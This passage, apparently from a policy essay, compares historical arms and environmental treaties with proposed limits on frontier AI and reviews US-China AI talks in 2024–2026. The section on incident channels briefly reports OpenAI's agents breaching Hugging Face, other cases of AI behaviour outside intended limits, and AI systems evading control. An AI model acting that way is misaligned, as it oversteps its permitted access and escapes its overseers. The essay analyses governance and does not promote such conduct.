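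CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. A government that suspected a rival of cheating on the Montreal Protocol had to worry about ozone damage and lost sales, but not about losing a war. Trade restrictions like the Protocol's might not deter a state that expected AI to give it a decisive lead.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is fast for a treaty but may be too slow for AI. The notice period before a vote and the wait afterwards together take about a year. Under Epoch AI's best guess about algorithmic progress, a fixed compute cap would become ten times looser in that time, because developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute.

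Montreal offers less guidance on how to loosen a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms and environmental treaties, including the two on ozone, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. The ozone treaties hardly needed such conditions, since few people wanted CFCs back once they had good substitutes. Most proposed limits on AI are meant to end eventually, because their supporters want the benefits of more capable systems once these are safe. The closest precedent in Montreal is the unused clause that let the parties cancel the final cut.

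## Arms treaties signed under uncertainty

Governments have also tried to limit weapons they did not fully understand. Their main worry in those talks, unlike in the talks on ozone and acid rain, was that a rival would cheat. In 1946 they discussed controls on the atomic bomb, whose power nobody doubted. In 1963 they restricted nuclear tests while scientists were still arguing about the harm from fallout. In 1972 they banned biological weapons, which many military officers considered nearly useless, and a 1977 convention covered weapons that hardly existed.

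### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, governments knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but American officials didn't know how much uranium the Soviet Union had or how soon it could build a bomb. Two of the American government's leading science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

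In March 1946 a group of American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a scheme that relied less on inspection. A United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant outside the agency would be a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The consultants wrongly believed that engineers could treat uranium so that it would fuel power stations but not bombs.

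Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version in June. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no state should be able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states outlaw the bomb, destroy all stocks within three months, and each punish their own offenders. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

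The two governments' most damaging disagreement was about what should happen first. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away after the survey having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both at the start. Gromyko's order put the risk on the United States instead, which would have destroyed its bombs and then had to trust that nobody was building new ones.

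Negotiators can sometimes solve this kind of problem by dividing a deal into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. That was hard here because some concessions were easier to reverse than others. A country can replace a bomb it has destroyed if it still has the factories, but it can't take back information about where its uranium is once a rival has it. Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper obstacle, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them so much of the Soviet Union that Stalin would have considered it a threat.

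In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Both governments understood the danger of the bomb's destructive power, but they also valued the bomb for that power.

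### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive dust around the world, and scientists disagreed about whether the small doses people received did any harm. The chemist Linus Pauling expected cancers and birth defects, while the physicist Edward Teller considered the risk trivial. When the US Atomic Energy Commission published a report on fallout in 1955, critics called it a biased defence of testing.

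Governments also disagreed about whether they could detect a secret test. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and recommended a network of 170 control posts, according to the National Security Archive. The United States then concluded from new data that underground explosions would be much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The two sides also disagreed again about order. According to a United Nations history, the Soviet Union wanted everyone to stop testing and then settle the controls, while the Western powers wanted the controls settled first.

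By the winter of 1962–63 the talks had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, and the Americans wanted at least seven. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year and that one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose at random have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. They would do better by visiting the most suspicious tremors, but how much better depended on seismology that the experts disputed. The Soviet government regarded every visit as an opportunity for espionage.

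Negotiators ended the deadlock by excluding underground nuclear tests. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Explosions in the air release debris that drifts across borders, so other countries could detect them without inspecting the site. Underground tests were hard to detect, but they kept most of their radioactivity in the ground. Allowing them removed the need for inspections and sacrificed little protection against fallout.

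Allowing underground tests made the dispute about fallout less important. Even a government that thought fallout harmless gave up little by signing, since its engineers could go on testing new weapons underground. The negotiation of the text was among the shortest in the history of arms control, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

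The three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved their tests underground and largely kept to the treaty. France and China did not join, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Most of the nuclear explosions in history took place after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but did little to slow the arms race.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

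By the late 1960s, many Western officials doubted that biological weapons were worth having. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them back to the attacker, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons to deter each other. President Nixon renounced the American biological arsenal in 1969, so the United States had little left to give up when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

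The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promised never to "develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents for hostile purposes. The convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and it had no routine inspections. Non-aligned states had asked for strict verification, but Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains that Cold War tensions led negotiators to postpone these demands. Verification would have been difficult anyway, because a laboratory that produces vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. A party that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members each had a veto.

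The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and at about the same time began what the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as a massive expansion of its own weapons work. According to the Atlantic Council, this secret programme, known as Biopreparat, had around 60,000 staff and could make tons of anthrax, smallpox and other agents a year. It was the largest biological weapons programme any country has had, and parts of it survived into the 1990s.

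In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause until the Russian government admitted the truth in 1992.

Inspectors might well have found an enterprise with 60,000 employees, or the threat of inspection might have kept it small. But the Soviet Union had spent years refusing intrusive inspections of nuclear tests, and it would probably have refused these as well. Insisting on inspections would then have meant having no convention, and the Soviet programme might have gone ahead anyway. The lack of inspections also left Soviet officials with no reliable way to confirm that the Americans had stopped. Parties later spent about a decade trying to add a verification system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the collapse of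 that effort to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### A ban on weapons that hardly existed

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to make it rain on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the main North Vietnamese supply route. The programme cost $21.6 million between 1967 and 1972, according to the Carnegie Council, and the Pentagon estimated that rainfall was sometimes 30% above average. Nobody could know how much rain would have fallen without it. The US Senate nonetheless called in 1973 for a treaty against using the environment as a weapon, and the Soviet Union wanted one too.

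American officials considered accepting no limits on environmental warfare, banning only techniques with widespread, long-term or especially severe effects, or banning all hostile use. The Defense Department preferred the middle option because it would let the armed forces keep using rain and fog as tactical weapons. This option would also be easier to verify, since other countries could probably detect a large change in the environment but might never notice a little extra rain. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* recommended it but warned that critics would see it as banning "everything except the things we know how to do".

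The critics would have had a point. At a meeting in August 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked what the middle option would prohibit, and his colleagues named earthquakes and tidal waves. One official thought the United States could already cause earthquakes, and another replied that it couldn't "unless the enemy moves onto the fault first". The US State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* also records a Defense Department official complaining that he had no idea what the Soviet Union could do in this field or why it wanted a treaty.

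Thirty-four states signed the Environmental Modification Convention in May 1977. It forbids hostile use of techniques that harm another party through "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". An understanding in the negotiating record, which is not part of the treaty, defines the three terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists, "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means "serious or significant disruption or harm" to people, resources or other assets. An effect needs to meet only one of these tests.

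The third test, unlike the first two, can't be measured, so two governments could disagree about whether the same flood caused significant disruption. Read literally, the convention may also set a lower threshold than American officials intended. Several seasons of cloud-seeding along a supply route could easily cover several hundred square kilometres and last for months, so if the extra rain did any damage, the convention might forbid the technique that the Defense Department had hoped to keep.

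It is hard to name a weapon that any state gave up because of the convention. Research remained legal, and Kissinger pointed out that the choice of option would make no operational difference until there was a war. The parties did agree in 1992 that the military use of herbicides could be a breach if it upset the ecological balance of a region, so the ban can cover at least one existing weapon. The convention might have mattered much more if somebody had learned to steer hurricanes. Joining required little of states, so it was not necessarily a mistake even though that never happened.

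### Narrow scope, early action and missing inspections

| Attempt | The danger as governments saw it | What they could not check | What they agreed | How it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Undisputed | Soviet research and uranium, and whether the United States would disarm | Nothing | Both sides built up arsenals |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Disputed harm from fallout | Underground tests | A ban on all other tests | Parties largely complied and tested underground |
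| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weapons of doubtful use | Laboratories and factories | A complete ban without inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Mostly speculative | Small changes in the weather | A ban above a vague threshold | Hardly tested |

Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons best in 1946, but they reached no agreement that year. Finke suggests that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war later led states to accept international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That may be so, but the treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States, which had as much reason as anyone to fear a nuclear war, did not have to open their weapons plants to inspectors.

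Limiting a treaty to what the parties can check worked well in 1963 because the tests that were easy to detect were also the ones that caused the fallout. In the environmental convention, the easily detected effects were mostly ones that nobody could produce. Negotiators who narrow a treaty should therefore ask how much of the danger it still covers.

The cases also give some support to acting before governments and their armed forces become attached to a weapon. How attached they are matters more than how much time has passed. Baruch presented his plan less than a year after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb, but he was already too late. American officials called it "the winning weapon", and Stalin's scientists were working on a Soviet bomb.

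How much harm it does to leave verification out of a treaty depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Suppose a state caught cheating would lose 50 units, and the chance of being caught without inspections is 2%, so the expected penalty is 1 unit. A government that values the forbidden weapon at 0.5 units has no reason to cheat, but one that values it at 5 does. If inspections raised the chance of being caught to 20%, the expected penalty would be 10 units and neither would cheat. American officials had good grounds for thinking biological weapons were nearly worthless, but the safety of the Biological Weapons Convention depended on whether Soviet officials thought so too.

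### The talks that nobody remembers

These patterns come from four well-known cases, which is a serious weakness because people write histories of treaties and spectacular failures and mostly forget the proposals that diplomats dropped. For instance, Zaidi and Dafoe consider the attempts between the world wars to put aviation under international control the next best comparison with the Baruch Plan, but few people have heard of those attempts.

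Studying only signed treaties can mislead. Suppose that governments held 40 sets of talks on narrow treaties and 10 on broad ones, and that a tenth of each succeeded. A historian who looked only at the signed treaties would find four narrow ones and one broad one, and might conclude that narrowing the scope helps, even though scope made no difference to the success rate.

Examples of failed treaties can also be chosen selectively. In 1946 the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets. He added that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, and that the major powers had built up large stocks anyway, as Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal* reports. But the protocol banned using these weapons, not stockpiling them, and the armies that fought in Europe in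 the Second World War hardly used gas against each other, so it could also be listed as a success.

One partial remedy is to examine what happened within each case instead of counting outcomes. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend this for the Baruch Plan, where a single shock might have changed the ending. In the test-ban talks, the evidence that narrowing a treaty's scope helps is more mixed than the result suggests. The United States proposed starting with atmospheric tests in 1959. In 1962, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, it joined Britain in offering a ban without inspections on all but underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both offers, then accepted much the same idea in 1963. If the talks had ended in 1962, the narrow ban would have counted as a failed proposal. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives some of the credit for the agreement to the Cuban missile crisis of October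 1962. Leaving out underground tests made an agreement possible, but reaching one also required a change in the politics.

This problem affects the evidence on verification less. One large breach proves that a state can sign a ban without inspections and secretly do the opposite, though it doesn't show how often states do so. That proof holds however many talks have been forgotten.

### How far AI resembles these weapons

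Several differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead AI development and already earn money from it. The world had also seen what the bomb did to two cities before the talks began, and there may be no such clear warning about AI. Finally, once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

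Other differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less completely. Some officials would now dispute the second claim.

A limit on very large training runs would be the closest equivalent of the 1963 treaty. Such runs need big data centres and a lot of electricity, which other governments have some chance of detecting from outside. Small training runs and improvements in algorithms would be the equivalent of underground tests, because they are hard to detect and the treaty would not cover them. But underground tests kept their fallout in the ground, while a dangerous model does as much harm whether its developers used a huge data centre or a better algorithm. The comparison therefore works best for people who think the danger comes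 mainly from the largest runs.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison for the misuse of models already in circulation. The equipment has many innocent uses, the work can take place almost anywhere, and a government can't assume a rival has no interest just because it has none itself.

Countries could also quarrel again over whether inspections or limits should come first. A country behind in AI might want the leader to stop training first, while the leader might want to inspect its rival's data centres before stopping. If inspectors learned how a rival trains its models, their country would keep that knowledge even if the treaty later collapsed, just as the United States would have kept what it learned from surveying Soviet uranium. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring only how much computation a data centre uses, but they would then learn little about what the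 models can do.

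## How disagreement about risk has shaped AI talks between states

The United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, so a treaty that left out either country would have little effect. Their officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

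In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because both understood the danger, neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the statement included no way to check compliance.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

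Under President Trump, AI became part of US-China trade talks. In September 2026 the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used these meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced afterwards that the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would create the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two outcomes. China's foreign ministry added that the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between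 their armed forces. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the small steps were worthwhile.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). China's official account of the meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention such an exchange. In that account, Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

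### What both governments said, and what only one did

| Date | Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | Stated | Stated |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Stated | Stated |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Stated | Stated |
| September 2026 | Both countries will call AI "super intelligence" | Stated | Official text uses "AI" |
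| November 2026 | AI must always remain under human control | Bessent used similar words before the meeting | Stated by Xi |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, in a television interview | Not in the official account |
| November 2026 | People take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview | Not in the official account |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have such guardrails, but that "we didn't get into the definition". This is Trump's account of a shared opinion, and it commits neither country to anything. On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Together, the remarks are consistent with almost any policy.

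Bessent's report about military decisions sounds firmer, but he gave two versions of it. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but probably not the second.

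Both versions are also weaker in one respect than the Lima statement, which required human *control*. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. China may well have agreed to all of this in private, but a negotiator who wanted to hold Beijing to it would have no Chinese text to quote.

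### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and some observers compare it to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, the public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

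The definition of an incident would greatly affect how much each government had to report. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes without endorsing it, suggests several kinds of incident that a common standard could cover, including autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and "behaviors outside intended limits". If the two governments had used only the wording about cyberattacks, the United States would probably have had to report the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Under the wording about behaviour, it might have had to report most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had listed by mid-October.

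The essay also proposes a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one in a New York state law. The parties would have to decide when the 72 hours begin. OpenAI found or disclosed many of its cases months after they happened. If the 72 hours begin when a company discovers an incident, a company that searches less carefully will have less to report.

According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each country to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Every alert could reveal a weakness in one of the reporting country's laboratories or show what an unreleased system can do. As long as nobody defines which incidents must be reported, a government can withhold an alert without breaking a promise.

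States could set up a hotline for AI emergencies before defining which incidents they must report, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. The two countries set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. But a possible nuclear explosion is easier to recognise than an AI system that has started to evade control. The engineers who notice the first signs may disagree about whether the system has a dangerous tendency or the test environment was badly sealed.

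### Two names for the technology

The American and Chinese texts from September, printed side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, but one uses "SI" where the other uses "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

This probably does no harm to the incident channel, since American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it makes the leaders' remarks harder to interpret. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for systems far more capable than people. When Trump says that he and Xi discussed SI and share a strong interest in it, a listener can't tell whether they talked about today's models, systems that might escape human control, or both.

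A treaty would have to define SI. A ban on developing SI would stop the whole industry under the White House's usage, but under the researchers' usage it might not affect any product now on sale.

### Warnings from a rival

Governments also have to decide whether a rival that warns of a danger believes in it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted new limits. An American official could take Xi's appeal as sincere, or as an attempt by China, which is behind, to slow the United States. Trump resisted limits because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so he had a reason to discount the appeal whether or not it was sincere.

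Chinese officials have grounds for a similar suspicion, since from their perspective American warnings about AI tend to come with measures that hold China back. Bessent calls some Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them in cyberattacks, and he concludes that American laboratories must stay ahead. The US government also restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

Suspicion of this kind makes warnings less informative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a training method is dangerous, and its rival then warns it about the method. The government believes there is a 90% chance that the rival would issue this warning if the method were dangerous, and a 60% chance that it would do so even if the method were safe, because a false alarm might slow a competitor. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the government's estimate of the danger from 20% to only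 (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%.

Now suppose the rival also stops using the method and lets others verify that it has stopped. A false alarm would then hurt the rival too, so the government might put the chance of one at 10% instead of 60%. The same calculation now gives a 69% chance that the warning is true. The warning has become believable even though the evidence about the training method hasn't changed.

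American chip controls don't convince China that the United States fears advanced AI, because they cost American chipmakers sales but don't slow American laboratories. Xi's appeals for human control of AI would persuade Washington more if China announced that it had halted a project of its own. Side payments can encourage governments to feign scepticism about a danger, but governments can also exaggerate one. Exaggeration may be harder to expose, because a government can usually find scientists who sincerely believe the exaggerated claims.

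Neither government has publicly accused the other of inventing dangers in these talks. That suspicion is inferred from their incentives and from how they combine warnings with restrictions.

### Divided advice at home

American officials disagree about how to weigh AI's dangers against US leadership. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected them in public. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the last day of Xi's visit, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments". That night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Greer may have meant only that the talks had produced nothing beyond what the negotiators had already prepared.

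Individual officials also weigh the two concerns against each other. Bessent has done more than any other American official to promote the channel, and he argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He sees no conflict between these positions because he thinks two competitors can agree that a person must take part in launching a major military operation. He and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have voiced different views on chip restrictions, though Bessent plays down the disagreement.

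China's leaders rarely argue about policy in public, so outsiders know much less about divisions there. Ministries with different jobs have taken part in China's talks with Washington, and a commerce ministry seeking access to chips may not share the priorities of a foreign ministry planning military crisis communications.

A foreign government has to guess which official will still have influence in a year. If Bessent left office, the understanding on military decisions would rest on interviews given by a former treasury secretary. A written agreement would reduce this problem, but the American officials would have to settle their disagreement first.

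### A shared list or a contest over definitions

The GCSP essay is more hopeful, arguing that the major powers are coming to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. In September 2025, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University had argued nearly the opposite in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), contending that warnings fail to produce cooperation because defining the risk has become a way for states to compete.

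In Dong's account, each power describes the danger of AI in a way that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies essential partners in controlling that risk. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, which uses its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety "a global public good", and so argues against leaving the subject to a few Western countries.

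Most of the evidence in the GCSP essay comes from domestic rules made by governments and organisations. South Korea's law, a Chinese technical framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a compute threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most capable systems. Developers in China and the United Arab Emirates have adopted procedures for testing dangerous capabilities. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights. These rules are good evidence that rule-makers in different countries have similar worries. Some of them also impose costs on a country's own companies, which would be odd if talk of risk were only meant to disadvantage foreigners.

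The agreements between governments contain much less. The September texts refer to "risks and benefits" without naming any danger. Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, which would match one item on the GCSP list, but the September announcements on AI mention only the dialogue and the channel. The essay heads its list "The four risks nobody disputes" but describes the fourth, loss of control, as the most debated.

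Later events also fit poorly with Dong's argument. In 2025 Dong identified the United States with warnings about existential risk, but a year later Trump was promising to prevent strong regulation while Xi insisted on human control. Dong could reply that stressing danger now suits China, because China would lose less from a limit on the country in the lead. That may be true, but if a government's warnings and reassurances are both treated as strategy, none of its statements could be evidence against the theory.

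Dong's account describes the talks better than the GCSP account, which is the better description of domestic rule-making. A domestic regulator can choose a definition without considering who gains from it abroad. When two rivals negotiate, each definition also determines whose models and secrets the rule will affect. Dong recommends several competing models of governance instead of one comprehensive framework, and practical safeguards regardless of how governments define the risk. The essay doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary or that talks are useless.

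### States with other priorities

Most governments will never train a frontier model, and many are more concerned about being shut out of the technology than about losing control of it. The GCSP essay notes that India and many developing countries ask who will have access to the best models and on what terms. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, which more than 140 countries sponsored, including the United States. China also courts these countries with open models that anyone can download.

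A government that fears bioterrorism wants to keep the weights of powerful models secret, while one without its own AI industry may see published weights as its best chance to catch up. Such a government could also see a compute cap as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage. European regulators and many campaigners are more concerned about discrimination, surveillance and other harms that people already suffer, which a treaty confined to future catastrophes would do little to address.

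The United States has opposed rules made by global bodies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and dozens of other countries supported. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. It later opposed the appointments to a new UN scientific panel on AI. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could still be valuable, but other governments might see it as a bargain made without consulting them.

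### Is uncertainty really the obstacle?

Perhaps the two governments would have agreed on little even if they had understood the dangers perfectly. Trump cited American leadership, not weak evidence, as his reason for resisting guardrails. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named those curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the consultant George Chen considered farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

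The results of the September summit are also far more precise about trade than about AI. The two sides agreed on better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the White House announced Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of coal a year in 2027 and 2028. For AI there are no figures at all. One could answer that coal comes in tonnes and danger doesn't. But negotiators who wanted a starting point could have borrowed the 10²⁶ FLOP that appears in both Chinese and American documents, or California's definition of a critical incident. They have published nothing of the kind, which suggests that a lack of will matters as well as a lack of knowledge. (They have also had only a few months, and it took eight years to get from the hotline to the agreement on nuclear incidents.)

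The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that distrust can block an agreement even when states agree about the danger. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both understood what the bomb could do, but they still refused to trust each other with it. Distrust does not always prevent agreement, however. The two governments distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, and they still signed the test ban of 1963 once they had found a limit that each could check.

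A government's interests are also hard to separate from its uncertainty about risk, because what it wants depends partly on what it believes. Suppose leading in AI is worth 10 units to a government, and an unrestrained race adds some chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 100 units. If its rival will accept the same limits, the government should prefer restraint when it puts that added chance above 10%. A government that puts it at 20% will want a treaty, while one that puts it at 0.1% will want to race, even though both value leadership equally. Outsiders may attribute the second government's choice to greed.

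Evidence from 2024 to 2026 suggests that distrust and commercial interest are still larger obstacles to agreement than scientific uncertainty. The public record contains no case in which the two governments wanted the same limit but failed to agree because the science was unclear. Uncertainty has instead made each government's warnings hard to prove and easy for the other to doubt.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced could help show which obstacle is greater. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests on comparable models, got the same results and still could not agree on what to report through the channel, their disagreement would be hard to attribute to scientific uncertainty.

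## Rules that parties with different fears can sign

In Lima, two governments affirmed human control over nuclear weapons without having to agree on what is wrong with AI. An official who thinks AI's abilities are illusory can sign such a statement to keep unreliable software away from launch decisions, while one who expects AI to become an autonomous power can sign it to avoid giving AI an arsenal.

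Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized". People agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper reasons. For example, voters who think people have duties to nature can support the same endangered species law as voters who want it because an obscure plant might contain a medicine.

Officials sometimes deliberately choose a rule that people can accept for different reasons. When the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission drew up guidelines for judges, some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and others to choose sentences that would deter crime. The members disagreed about the ranking and had no data linking small changes in sentences to crime rates, so they started from the average of past sentences. *An International Agreement to Prevent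 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly bases its compute cap on the size of existing models. Sunstein concedes that past sentences may reflect ignorance or prejudice, which the guidelines would then repeat. A cap based on existing models would likewise repeat any mistake about whether those models are safe.

This approach also makes it easier to give way. Sunstein writes that when judges decide a case without ruling on the losing side's theory, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Similarly, a government could accept a limit on AI without admitting that its rival was right about the danger.

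In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy. They hoped that researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, could work with researchers worried about much more capable future systems. One of their examples was military AI, on which campaigners from both groups had already cooperated for years. They recommend such agreements as a stopgap when a dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. But an early deal may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy.

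### When the disagreement returns

Stix and Maas consider a vague agreement the worst result. If everyone agrees only that developers should be responsible, nobody has to do anything specific, and people stop arguing about what "responsible" means. A certification scheme with named tests gives developers specific requirements to meet. By this standard, the "minimum guardrails" that Trump described after Shenzhen are still only a principle.

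Even a precise rule can revive a dispute that it had let the parties avoid. Sunstein accepts that no rule contains all the instructions for its own interpretation. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour causes little argument until a driver breaks it to get a dying passenger to hospital. To decide that case, people have to say what the limit is for.

Suppose two governments agree to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on any training run. A developer takes a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and trains it further with another 5 × 10²³. A government that signed because it fears loss of control will add the two figures and find that they exceed the cap, since its concern is the finished model, while one that signed to save money on a race will count two lawful runs. There may be no court to settle the matter between states, as there would be within a country, so each government can act on its own reading.

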